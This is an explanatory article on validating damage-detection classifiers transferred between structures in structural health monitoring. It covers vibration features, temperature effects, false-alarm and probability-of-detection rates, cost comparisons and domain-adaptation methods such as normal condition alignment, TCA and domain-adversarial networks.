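# Transferring damage detectors between structures: how to validate a classifier when the new structure has few labels

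## Damage detection, scarce labels and the reason for moving a classifier

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors to judge the condition of a structure, such as a bridge, an aircraft wing or a wind turbine. The sensors may be fixed to the structure or pass over it. SHM supplements inspection, which costs money and can miss damage. *Transfer learning for population-based structural health monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from Sheffield (Poole, 2025), notes that the Malahide Viaduct in Ireland collapsed three days after an inspection. Poole defines damage as a change in a structure's material or geometry that compromises its performance or safety, now or later. Sensors can't measure damage directly, so software takes their records of acceleration, strain or temperature and computes damage-sensitive features, which are quantities that change with damage. A damage detector is a classifier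 that uses these features to label the structure as healthy or damaged, or to give a more detailed label.

Training a damage classifier requires examples of damage, and engineers usually have none from the structure they want to protect. They can instead train it on data from a similar structure that has been damaged, then adapt it to the new one. The same shortage makes the adapted classifier hard to validate, because engineers have few or no examples of damage on the new structure to test it on.

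### How damage shows in vibration

Every structure vibrates most readily at certain rates, called its natural frequencies and measured in hertz (cycles per second). At each natural frequency the structure moves in a characteristic pattern, called the mode shape. A frequency and its shape together are called a mode. In the first vertical mode of a simple span, the whole deck bows up and down; in the second, one half rises while the other falls. Wind and passing traffic usually shake a bridge enough for engineers to identify several modes from accelerometer data.

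Damage reduces a structure's stiffness, which lowers its vibration frequencies. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* vibrates at a frequency of √(*k*/*m*)/2π, so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%. A bridge has many vibration modes, and a crack most affects the modes that bend the deck at the crack. Damage in different places therefore changes the frequencies in different patterns, which makes it possible to locate damage as well as detect it.

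The Z24 bridge, a concrete motorway overpass in Switzerland, shows the size of these effects. Before its demolition in 1998, researchers damaged it in stages and measured its vibration after each one. Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, list six natural frequencies for every stage. Lowering one pier by 95 mm reduced the first frequency from 3.88 to 3.69 Hz (4.9%) and the third from 9.83 to 9.25 Hz (5.9%). Near the end of the tests, the team ruptured some of the tendons, the steel cables that hold the concrete in compression. Three rounds of ruptures barely changed the first frequency, from 3.84 to 3.83 Hz, or the fifth, from 11.70 to 11.71 Hz. Brincker and colleagues point out that vibration reflects stiffness, not strength. A detector that relies on frequencies alone can miss damage that matters a great deal to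 safety, however well it is trained.

In the hierarchy that Poole takes from the engineer Anders Rytter, a system may detect that damage is present, locate it, classify its type, quantify its extent and, at the highest level, predict the remaining life of the structure. Each level generally requires more information than the one below. According to the 2007 axioms of SHM by Worden, Farrar and colleagues, which UC San Diego reproduces, engineers can tell whether and where a structure is damaged without labelled examples, but generally need them to establish the type and severity of the damage.

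### Weather and traffic move the same features

Temperature, as well as damage, can change a structure's stiffness. Warm asphalt is softer than cold asphalt, bearings expand and stick, and soil freezes. Mahowald, Maas and colleagues found, in *Some conclusions from the measurements of temperatures and their gradients on eigenfrequencies*, that the first natural frequency of a bridge at Useldange in Luxembourg fell by about 0.7% for each degree of warming. A change of 20°C therefore shifts the frequency by about 14%, while severe damage to a concrete bridge typically shifts it by about 10%. They call Useldange perhaps an extreme case, with its unusually thick asphalt and two nearly rigid supports.

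Z24's frequencies were less sensitive to temperature in warm weather, changing by roughly 0.1% per degree, but they rose sharply below freezing. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes the rise to stiffening of the deck, and frozen surfacing is probably part of the cause. Over the year before demolition, the air temperature ranged from −9°C to 36°C. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the resulting change in the frequencies at about 30%, against about 7% for the deliberate damage. At 0.1% per degree, warm weather accounts for only a few percentage points of that change, so most of it must come from frost. Monitoring only from April to October would have missed the frost effect.

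Smaller temperature effects can also cause trouble. Hekič, Kalin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature-Induced Variability in Bridge Dynamic Response*, tracked a full-scale research bridge in Germany for about two weeks in spring and saw frequency shifts of 1–2%, similar to what early damage may cause. Four of the five modes dropped in frequency as the bridge warmed and one rose. The frequencies also lagged behind the temperature, since concrete takes time to warm through, and even the best fit to temperature explained only about a quarter of the variation. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2025) reports that seasonal temperature made one mode of a highway overpass vanish, which would leave a classifier that relies on that mode without one of its inputs.

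Traffic adds mass to a bridge, which can change its natural frequencies. *Effect of vehicle weight on natural frequencies of bridges* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2003) compared vibration records of heavy vehicles with those of cars on three bridges. The measured frequencies differed by up to 5.4% on a 46 m span, but the difference was hardly detectable on the two longer bridges. Changes unrelated to damage also affect other structures and other kinds of measurement. *Systematic critical review of structural health monitoring under environmental and operational variability* (Rezazadeh, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) shows that ultrasonic pulses crossing an undamaged carbon-fibre plate arrive later and weaker as the plate warms from 0 to 30 and 60°C.

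Engineers correct for these effects, usually by fitting a curve of frequency against temperature and analysing the residuals, but considerable scatter remains. At Useldange, the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.10 Hz, on a frequency of about 4.5 Hz, partly because the steel and concrete were rarely at the same temperature. Keeping only the readings from thermally steady periods cut that scatter by about a quarter but discarded most of the data.

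### Novelty detectors and classifiers

The simplest method, novelty detection, needs no damage data. An engineer records features while the structure is in its normal condition (the state taken as undamaged, usually at the start of monitoring), estimates their spread, and sets an alarm for readings outside it. Unfamiliar conditions other than damage, such as the first hard frost, also set off the alarm, so the normal-condition record has to cover the full range of weather and use.

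The Useldange figures indicate roughly what damage such an alarm can detect. Suppose it sounds when a temperature-corrected reading falls three standard deviations, or 0.30 Hz, below the line, and the scatter follows a normal distribution. Damage that lowers the frequency by 10% (0.45 Hz) then triggers it on about 93% of readings, while damage that lowers the frequency by 2% (0.09 Hz) triggers it on fewer than 2%. Averaging many readings helps, but less than it would if they were independent, because readings taken an hour apart share the same weather.

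After a novelty alarm, the owner still has to work out what has happened and whether to close the bridge. Engineers use a supervised classifier to answer this, training it on readings with labels such as "healthy", "pier settlement" or "cracked girder". The training data must contain labelled examples of every condition the classifier is to recognise. *Population-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Gardner, Bull and colleagues, 2022) gives this requirement as the reason why monitoring a single structure in industry often stops at novelty detection, because no classifier can assign a reading to a type of damage that nobody has yet seen and labelled on that structure.

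### Why damage labels are scarce

Poole lists three ways to get such examples. Engineers can damage the structure on purpose, wait for damage to occur and inspect it, or simulate the damage with a computer model, which will always differ somewhat from the real structure.

Owners do not let anyone damage a working bridge, so researchers have run damage tests on bridges due for demolition. Z24 was to be demolished to make room for a railway. The S101 bridge in Austria, on which researchers ran damage tests over four days in December 2008, had structural problems and stood in the way of extra motorway lanes, according to *Unsupervised Learning Methods for Data-Driven Vibration-Based Structural Health Monitoring*. openLAB, the German research bridge of Hekič and colleagues, was built because such opportunities are rare. Its builders designed the 45 m structure to reproduce common deficiencies,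 since there is little real-world data for validating detection methods (Jansen, Herbers and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge*).

Waiting for damage is slow because engineers design structures to fail rarely, and each label requires an inspection. Occasionally it yields labelled data, as it did on the Vänersborg bridge in Sweden, a steel railway bridge from the 1910s that lifts to let ships pass. In March 2023 its monitoring service detected an abrupt change, and an emergency inspection found a large crack in one of the members. *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) contains records of 64 bridge openings from before, during and after the fracture, but they cover only one kind of damage at one location on this bridge.

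### Source and target structures

Population-based SHM pools data and labels from several similar structures. In Gardner and colleagues' example, one turbine in a wind farm has hub damage, another has blade damage and a third has tower damage, so the farm as a whole has labels for all three kinds of damage even though no single turbine does. A classifier is trained on labelled data from one structure, called the source structure, and transferred to another, called the target structure.

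Populations differ in how alike their members are. Turbines of one model on one site form a homogeneous population. They share a design; their differences come from manufacturing tolerances and ground conditions. Highway bridges form a heterogeneous population because their spans, supports and materials differ. Gardner and colleagues treat a single Gnat training aircraft as two members of a population, one before and one after its inspection panels were refitted, because a repair changes mass and stiffness enough to shift the data.

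How far design differences shift the data is easy to work out for a uniform cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. Its *n*-th natural frequency, in radians per second, is

ωₙ = (βₙ/*L*)² √(*EI*/ρ*A*)

where *L* is the length, *E* the stiffness of the material, *I* a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending, ρ the density, *A* the cross-sectional area and βₙ a constant that depends only on how the beam is held. Make the beam 10% longer and every frequency drops by 17%, several times the fall that a lowered pier caused on Z24. A classifier trained on the shorter beam would call the longer one badly damaged from the first day. The constants βₙ are the same for both beams, however, so the frequencies keep the same ratios to one another. Regularities of this kind are what domain adaptation exploits when it transforms the data of one or both structures so that a single classifier can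 serve the two.

### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

What a transfer can and cannot correct depends on which part of the data differs between the structures. Take 1,000 labelled readings of the first natural frequency on a source bridge, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Frequency | Healthy | Damaged | All readings | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.8 Hz | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
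| 3.8 Hz or above | 860 | 40 | 900 | 4% |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The "All readings" column gives the marginal distribution, or how often each feature value occurs regardless of label. Here, 10% of readings are low and 90% are high. The last column gives the conditional distribution, the probability of each label for a given feature value. A low reading means damage 60% of the time. Dividing the four middle cells by 1,000 gives the joint distribution, the probability of each feature value and label occurring together. Any two of these distributions determine the third for feature values that have readings, because joint = conditional × marginal. In the first row, 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, which matches the 60 damaged readings out of 1,000.

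On a target with no labels, an engineer can fill in only the "All readings" column. The classifier depends on the last column, which can change even when the physics stays the same. Suppose a second bridge responds to damage exactly as the first does but is damaged only 1% of the time instead of 10%. Of 1,000 readings, 10 then come from damage and 6 of those are low, alongside 44 low readings from the healthy state. The share of low readings that mean damage falls from 60% to 12%. If the bridges also differ in span, the 3.8 Hz boundary is in the wrong place. A bad enough mismatch causes negative transfer, in which the borrowed data leave the target with more error than its own data would.

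### What labels the target can offer

When monitoring starts, the target structure normally has only healthy data. Engineers can use it to check for false alarms in the weather and traffic seen so far, but any estimate of the missed-damage rate has to come from the source structure. Calling the data "healthy" is also a judgement, because many existing structures have no measurements from their original sound condition, as Zhang and Liang (2025) note in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, a review of 68 studies. If a sixty-year-old bridge already has a crack when the sensors are installed, the crack is recorded as part of its healthy condition.

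Months or years later, the engineer has a long run of unlabelled readings that may include damage. Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) write in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* that most research on adaptation in population-based SHM has started from such data and assumed that it may cover every condition of interest. They consider this unrealistic because a structure passes through its conditions one at a time, and a target structure may have been only healthy so far.

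Inspections eventually add a few labelled cases. As Poole and colleagues stress, an inspector can establish only the structure's present condition, so someone has to decide on the day whether a reading justifies a visit. Odd readings from the past generally stay unlabelled for good. At Vänersborg, an emergency inspection found the crack after an abrupt fracture, so the resulting labels don't show how small a crack the same system would have detected.

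## Setting the error rates the detector must meet

The error rates a detector must meet depend on how the owner responds to its alarms, because the possible responses differ greatly in cost. The owner may send an inspector, restrict heavy vehicles or close the structure. *Towards risk-informed PBSHM* (2023) recommends that engineers assign costs to the possible failures and responses at the outset, and use those costs to guide the choice of sensors, features and classifier.

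### What each error costs

Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, weigh keeping a bridge open against closing it. If an open bridge fails, the costs are rebuilding, deaths, detours and lost time. Closing it before it fails avoids the deaths but not the other costs, and closing a sound bridge still causes detours and lost time. For the Vänersborg railway bridge, they value a life at €1.67 million and rebuilding at €5,000 per square metre. At those values, ten deaths cost about fifteen times as much as rebuilding the 42 m span.

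Their method closes the bridge once the predicted probability of failure passes a threshold, which is set to minimise the expected cost. The threshold falls as failure becomes more expensive relative to detours. Near the crack at Vänersborg the threshold was about 0.06%, but the method would not have closed the bridge when the crack appeared if it predicted only a month or less ahead. The calculation used some later readings, so it is a demonstration on past data, not a field test. The crack clearly justified an inspection, which costs far less than a closure.

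In general, a response pays for itself when

share of alarms that are real × loss avoided by responding > cost of responding

Suppose, for illustration, that finding damage in time avoids a loss of €5 million. An inspection costing €5,000 is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,000 is real, while a closure costing €500,000 is worthwhile only if more than one in ten is real.

Minimising cost can lead to more risk than a regulator would accept. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) found that the cheapest policy repaired a structure once its failure probability reached 1 in 1,000, which implies failure rates above those that authorities typically accept. It then repeated the analysis with an imposed limit of 1 in 100,000. A limit like this restricts how much damage a detector may miss, however much false alarms cost.

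### The confusion table and the trouble with accuracy

A confusion table shows how many times each of a test's four possible outcomes occurred. The one below comes from an example in the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on measuring how well inspection methods find flaws. Inspectors test 10,000 parts, 30 of them defective, and correctly classify 90% of the defective parts and 90% of the sound ones.

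| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 27 | 997 | 1,024 |
| No alarm | 3 | 8,973 | 8,976 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The columns give a missed-detection rate of 3/30, or 10%, and a false-alarm rate of 997/9,970, also 10%. Their complements are the true positive rate (27/30) and the true negative rate (8,973/9,970). The first row gives the share of alarms that are real, which the owner needs to know when an alarm sounds. Only 27 of the 1,024 alarms, or 2.6%, are real, because so few of the parts are defective.

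Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, write it as

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × true negative rate + *p* × true positive rate

where *p* is the share of cases that are damaged. Here *p* is 0.003, so accuracy is 0.997 × 0.9 + 0.003 × 0.9 = 90%. A program that reports "healthy" every time has a true negative rate of 1 and a true positive rate of 0, and it scores 99.7%. It beats the real inspection by almost ten points while missing every defect.

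Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, partly fixes this by scoring the inspection at 90% and the useless program at 50%. But it weights a percentage point of missed damage the same as a percentage point of false alarms, and the two are rarely equally serious, so it is better to report both rates separately.

### How many alarms are real

A monitoring system checks the same structure every day, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At 1% a day, a structure has 3.65 false alarms a year. If damage begins once in 1,000 structure-years and the detector catches 90% of it, there are 0.0009 real alarms a year, so about one alarm in 4,000 is real.

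If λ is the yearly rate at which damage begins, *d* the share caught and *f* the daily false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = λ*d* / (λ*d* + 365*f*)

The table applies this to four false-alarm rates, with the invented costs from above deciding which responses are worthwhile.

| Daily false-alarm rate | False alarms per structure per year | Alarms that are real | Worthwhile response |
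|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | 1 in 4,000 | none |
| 0.1% | 0.365 | 1 in 400 | inspect |
| 0.01% | 0.0365 | 1 in 40 | inspect |
| 0.001% | 0.00365 | 1 in 5 | inspect or close |

Catching 100% of damage instead of 90% would hardly change the third column. Almost all the improvement comes from cutting false alarms, because healthy days far outnumber days when damage begins.

With one check a day on a single structure, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% means an average of one false alarm in 274 years, which is hard to confirm. The Department of Defense handbook calls for at least 1,000 independent opportunities for a false alarm to support a rate below 0.1%. By the same proportion, a rate below 0.001% needs at least 100,000 independent daily checks.

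Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but errors on different days are not independent. A cold spell that causes a false alarm on Monday will probably cause another on Tuesday. If the errors were independent, a detector with a 1% daily false alarm rate would give false alarms on three given days only once in a million. Waiting until the weather changes is a better test, because damage remains after a thaw, but the owner then leaves a possibly damaged structure in use for longer. The required share of damage caught therefore needs a deadline, such as 90% within two weeks of onset.

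### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more damage but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

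Vieira and colleagues favour AUROC because it does not depend on the share of damaged cases, which is usually far higher in a laboratory dataset than in service. The Department of Defense handbook advises against ROC curves for the same reason. Engineers developed them in the Second World War to judge how well radio receivers identified enemy aircraft, when perhaps more than half of what the receivers picked up was hostile. Defects are much rarer, and a ROC curve does not show how few alarms will be real or how detection varies with defect size.

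AUROC can compare two classifiers on the same test data, but it is a poor guide to performance in service because it averages over false-alarm rates that no owner would tolerate. Suppose the scores of healthy and damaged readings follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.99. The detector catches 83% of damaged readings when the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 16% when it is set for 0.001%. A detector with a published AUROC of 0.99 could therefore miss most damage at the setting a bridge owner would need.

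### Probability of detection and the 90/95 requirement

Small cracks are harder to find than large ones, so a single missed-detection rate depends on the sizes of the cracks in the test. Engineers who inspect aircraft parts with ultrasound or electric currents instead report a probability of detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. The Department of Defense handbook stresses that the aim is to learn the size of the largest crack an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find.

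When the instrument gives a numerical signal, the usual method fits a straight line to signal against crack length *a*, often after taking logarithms:

signal = β₀ + β₁*a* + noise

The noise has standard deviation σ. If an alarm sounds when the signal exceeds a threshold *T*, then

POD(*a*) = Φ((β₀ + β₁*a* − *T*)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The length at which POD reaches 90% is called a₉₀. Because a test uses a limited number of cracks, engineers also calculate a₉₀/₉₅, an upper limit on a₉₀ with 95% confidence. If they repeated the whole study many times, the limit would exceed the true a₉₀ in 95% of the repetitions. An inspection has "90/95" capability at that length.

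The handbook is only guidance, but other bodies do require 90/95. NASA, for example, expects at least 90/95 detection from inspections of fracture-critical hardware, meaning parts in which a crack could cause a disaster. The figure covers only missed damage. Lowering the threshold reduces a₉₀/₉₅ but raises the false-alarm rate, so a 90/95 claim means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Repeated readings from a fixed sensor

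The handbook's method assumes that inspectors examine each crack once. A fixed sensor may read the same crack thousands of times as it grows, and those readings are not independent. Most of the variation in signal comes from differences between cracks of the same length, which repeated readings of one crack cannot reveal. An engineer who treats 1,000 readings of ten cracks as readings of 1,000 different cracks will calculate an a₉₀/₉₅ that is much too short.

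Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) offer two replacements in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*. The simpler one uses only each crack's length when the alarm first sounded. In one experiment, ultrasonic sensors monitored 13 growing cracks in beams like those in a helicopter's frame. The lengths at detection averaged 5.43 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. If they follow a normal distribution, a₉₀ is 5.43 + 1.28 × 0.68 = 6.3 mm. For a₉₀/₉₅, the 1.28 rises to 2.16 to allow for the small sample, which gives 6.9 mm.

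Their second method uses readings from around the threshold and fits a separate line of signal against length for each crack. The spread of those lines represents the variation between cracks. On the same data, it gives an a₉₀ of 5.9 mm and an a₉₀/₉₅ of 6.6 mm. These are slightly shorter than the first method's values, partly because the second method estimates when the signal crosses the threshold instead of using the next reading.

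The choice of method matters more when there are fewer cracks or the variation is larger. In a test of vacuum sensors on ten specimens, the first method gave an a₉₀/₉₅ of 3.0 to 4.5 mm, depending on which well-fitting distribution was used, and the second gave 2.4 mm. Ten specimens are too few to show which distribution is right, and Xia and colleagues suggest choosing a suitably conservative one.

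Xia and colleagues call for a justification before a POD curve measured on flat plates is applied to anything else. Pooling data from several structures does not solve this. The handbook shows a single curve fitted to the combined inspections of four engine disks, and that curve represents none of the four. An engineer who pools data from several source bridges and quotes one detection rate for a new bridge risks the same mistake.

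The other limit is that these methods cover a sensor monitoring a known place for a crack. Xia and colleagues note that monitoring wider areas still needs its own POD methods. For a whole bridge, the engineer must first decide how to define damage size. Stiffness loss is a natural choice for vibration data, but the ruptured tendons on Z24 barely changed two of the frequencies, so POD against stiffness loss would leave out some of the damage that matters most.

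### What a transferred detector has to beat

A transferred detector can score well on the target structure and still not be worth installing. The alternatives are a novelty detector trained on the target's own healthy data, scheduled inspection, and doing nothing.

The novelty detector needs no data from a source structure. Li and colleagues trace such alarms in civil engineering to control charts, a technique from factory quality control. Comparing the novelty detector with the transferred classifier is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate on the target structure, since either can catch more damage by raising more alarms. If the classifier also identifies the type of damage, the owner should value that information separately.

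Scheduled inspection is a strong baseline for a damage detector. According to *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021), simple rules for a single component, such as inspecting at regular intervals or when its failure probability passes a fixed threshold, cost about the same as plans from far more elaborate optimisation. The detector should also be compared with a well-chosen schedule. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* optimised the schedule for a structure without sensors and found that it should be inspected every five years.

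Doing nothing is the equivalent of the program that always reports "healthy". Its cost is the loss from damage that nobody finds in time.

The next table compares the options for one structure, using the earlier invented costs and damage rate and leaving out the cost of the sensors. It assumes that damage causes the €5 million loss two years after it begins, that inspectors never miss damage, and that the novelty detector catches half of all damage in time.

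| Policy | Expected loss per year | Inspections per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Inspect every five years | €3,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Novelty detector, 50% caught, 0.001% false alarms a day | €2,500 | €21 | €2,521 |
| Transferred detector, 90% caught, 0.001% false alarms a day | €500 | €23 | €523 |
| Transferred detector, 90% caught, 1% false alarms a day | €500 | €18,255 | €18,755 |

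With a 1% false-alarm rate, the transferred detector costs almost four times as much as doing nothing. At a 0.001% rate, it saves about €2,000 a year over the novelty detector, but only if it catches 90% of damage on the target. If it catches less than half, the novelty detector is the better choice. Healthy data from the target is not enough to determine how much damage the transferred detector catches.

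## Adapting the classifier without damage labels

The simplest way to adapt a classifier to a structure with only healthy readings is to shift and rescale the structure's features, which takes little data. More flexible methods reshape the features using large sets of unlabelled readings, but most of them work properly only if those readings include some taken after damage. Other methods use target labels, a population of similar structures or a computer model.

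### Normal condition alignment

Normal condition alignment (NCA) gives the target's healthy data the same mean and standard deviation as the source's. Each target reading *x* becomes

*z* = ((*x* − target mean) / target standard deviation) × source standard deviation + source mean

where all four statistics come from healthy data. The engineer does this separately for each feature, then gives *z* to the source classifier.

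Suppose a natural frequency of the source bridge has a healthy mean of 4.00 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz, and the same mode on the target has a mean of 5.00 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz. The source classifier reports damage below 3.90 Hz. A target reading of 4.85 Hz is three standard deviations below the target's mean, so it maps to 4.00 − 3 × 0.04 = 3.88 Hz, and the classifier reports damage. Without the mapping, the target's frequency would have to fall by more than 22% before the classifier reported damage.

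Poole, Gardner and colleagues proposed NCA in *On statistic alignment for domain adaptation in structural health monitoring* (2022). The method assumes that the structure was undamaged when monitoring began and that, in each feature, source and target data differ only by a shift and a scale. The second assumption must hold for damaged readings too, although the engineer calculates the shift and scale from healthy ones.

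The scale is the weaker part of the second assumption. In the example, NCA maps a drop of 0.15 Hz on the target to a drop of 0.12 Hz on the source, because each is three standard deviations of healthy scatter. But that scatter comes mostly from weather and traffic, while the drop from damage depends on where the structure loses stiffness and how much. If thicker asphalt raised the target's healthy standard deviation to 0.10 Hz, the same 0.15 Hz drop would be only 1.5 standard deviations. It would map to 3.94 Hz, and the classifier would miss the damage.

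A poor sample of healthy data causes the opposite error. Suppose the engineer calibrates the target on a few mild days and gets a standard deviation of 0.025 Hz instead of 0.05 Hz. A harmless reading of 4.925 Hz then appears to be three standard deviations below the mean, so it also maps to 3.88 Hz and sets off a false alarm. With the right standard deviation, it would have mapped to 3.94 Hz. The error moves the alarm limit on the target from 4.875 Hz to about 4.94 Hz. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.6% to 10.6%.

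Estimating a standard deviation well takes more data than estimating a mean. For *n* independent readings from a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) of its value, which is 20% for 14 readings and 9% for 70. A real bridge needs more readings than this formula suggests because its readings are not independent. In their 2025 tests on laboratory bridges, Poole and colleagues started from samples of 14 or 70 readings and repeated the tests 100 times with different data. In the worst repeats, the scale was so far off that damaged readings from the two bridges landed in separate regions. In the tests with 70 readings, the classifier did better on average with NCA than without it, but much worse than one trained on labelled target data. Poole and colleagues were able to correct the mapping using labels collected later.

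The usual remedy is to calibrate on source and target readings taken in similar conditions. One of the laboratory bridges had only room-temperature data, so Poole and colleagues aligned it using readings above 23°C from both structures. This avoids comparing winter readings from one bridge with summer readings from another, but it gives no information about how the target behaves in frost.

The shift-and-scale assumption also requires the feature to describe the same kind of motion on both structures. Engineers can check this with the modal assurance criterion (MAC), which scores how alike two mode shapes are from 0 to 1. *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (2025) uses the MAC to choose features. A variant of NCA also matches the correlations between features, which allows for a rotation between the two sets of data. This variant needs more healthy readings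 than features, preferably many more.

Poole and colleagues (2022) simulated two three-storey buildings, one with frequencies about twice those of the other. After NCA, a simple classifier trained on one building located the damaged storey on the other without error. The assumption of a shift and a scale held almost exactly because the buildings differed only in size and material and the simulated response was linear. It may not hold as closely for pairs of real bridges.

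### Matching whole distributions

NCA matches two numbers per feature. Discrepancy-based methods try to match the whole marginal distribution, including its shape. Most of them measure the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function φ expands each reading into many new quantities, and the MMD is the distance between the averages of those quantities for the two structures:

MMD² = ‖average of φ(source) − average of φ(target)‖²

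If φ leaves readings unchanged, this is the squared difference between the two means. If φ adds squares and higher powers, the averages also differ when the spread or shape differs. In practice, nobody computes φ. Engineers choose a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two readings are, and use the equivalent formula

MMD² = average *k* within source + average *k* within target − 2 × average *k* between source and target

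With the common Gaussian kernel, two readings have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The MMD is zero when source and target readings are, on average, as similar to each other as to readings from their own structure.

Transfer component analysis (TCA) finds new features in which the MMD is small. The engineer pools the readings from both structures, computes the matrix *K* of similarities between every pair, and looks for weights *W* that minimise

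tr(*W*ᵀ*KMKW*) + μ tr(*W*ᵀ*W*)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the MMD in the new features, with *M* holding the weights that form the averages. The second term penalises large weights, and μ sets how strongly. A constraint fixes the variance of the new features, since otherwise the best solution would turn every reading into the same number. The new features are *KW*, and the engineer trains a classifier on the source's part of them and applies it to the target's.

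TCA needs enough unlabelled readings from both structures to represent their distributions. It assumes that matching the marginal distributions also matches the conditional ones, but the marginals can match when the conditionals do not. Engineers also have no target labels for tuning the method. In their 2022 study, Poole and colleagues set the kernel's width to the median distance between readings and simply chose 0.1 for μ. The new features are not in hertz, so engineers can no longer check whether a mapped reading indicates a stiffer or softer structure.

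Engineers also use TCA on a single structure. *A novel interpretable domain adaptive framework for robust damage detection* (Rezazadeh et al., 2026) cites work that used it to reduce the effect of temperature on electrical impedance readings. Because all the readings come from the same structure, it is more plausible that similar readings mean similar conditions.

TCA can fail when the initial gap between structures is large. In the three-storey simulation, it did no better than the unadapted classifier, even though the target data covered every type of damage. In a harder simulated transfer, from a three-storey building to a seven-storey one, TCA failed on its own but improved on NCA when applied after it. Poole and colleagues therefore recommend aligning the means and standard deviations first. The seven-storey target also had unlabelled readings from every damage class, so the result does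 not show that TCA would help a structure with only healthy data.

### Pseudo-labels

Joint distribution adaptation tries to match each class separately, so that healthy readings line up with healthy readings and cracked girders with cracked girders. Since the target has no labels, the method substitutes pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own predictions. Gardner, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of population-based SHM, Part III*, describe the procedure:

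1. Map the source and target readings to features with a small overall MMD, as in TCA.
2. Train a classifier on the mapped source readings and use it to label the target readings.
3. For each class, compute the MMD between the source readings with that label and the target readings with that pseudo-label.
4. Find a new mapping that minimises the sum of the overall MMD and the class MMDs, then return to step 2 for several rounds.

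Balanced distribution adaptation works the same way but adds a factor that sets the weight of the overall MMD relative to the class MMDs. The best value depends on the target's labels, so in 2022 Poole and colleagues used the suggested default of 0.5.

The method assumes that most of the first pseudo-labels are right. If the first mapping puts the target's settled-pier readings among the source's cracked-girder readings, step 2 labels them as cracked girders and step 4 moves the two groups even closer together. The MMD falls with each round even though the labels are wrong. In the worst case that Gardner and colleagues describe, two classes swap places, and the transferred classifier labels each as the other.

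### Adversarial networks

Adversarial methods replace the MMD with a neural network that learns to tell the two structures apart. The standard design, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), has three parts. A feature extractor turns raw data into features, a classifier predicts the condition from those features, and a discriminator predicts which structure they came from. Wang, Michau and Fink (2020), in *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis*, set out the training, which repeats these steps many times:

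1. Take a batch of labelled source readings and a batch of unlabelled target readings, and pass both through the extractor.
2. Compute the classification loss, which is the classifier's error on the source readings.
3. Compute the domain loss, which is the discriminator's error in naming the structure that each reading came from.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the classification loss, and the discriminator to reduce the domain loss.
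5. Adjust the extractor to reduce the classification loss and *increase* the domain loss.

The extractor therefore minimises

classification loss − λ × domain loss

where λ sets the strength of the alignment. Software does step 5 by reversing the sign of the domain loss's gradient before it reaches the extractor. If training succeeds, the features are good for classifying damage but useless for telling the structures apart. The approach is still in use for machine faults. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis* (2026) uses it for a first, coarse alignment of several labelled and unlabelled source machines.

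A DANN can handle raw signals and complicated differences between structures, but it has many more weights to fit than NCA and so needs more data. Its results also depend on its random starting weights, so Poole and colleagues averaged 100 training runs in 2022. Zhang and Liang describe a conditional version that gives the classifier's predictions to the discriminator so that alignment accounts for class. Like pseudo-labelling, this version depends on those predictions being right. Zhang and Liang also counted more studies of statistical methods, such as TCA, than of adversarial ones each year, which they attribute to statistical methods being easier to interpret.

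### When the target has only healthy data

Discrepancy-based, pseudo-label and adversarial methods all compare the full set of source readings with the available target readings. According to *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019), most early work on machine faults assumed that the unlabelled target data covered most fault types. When the target has only healthy readings, these methods should not try to match the two sets perfectly, because the source set also includes readings from damaged structures.

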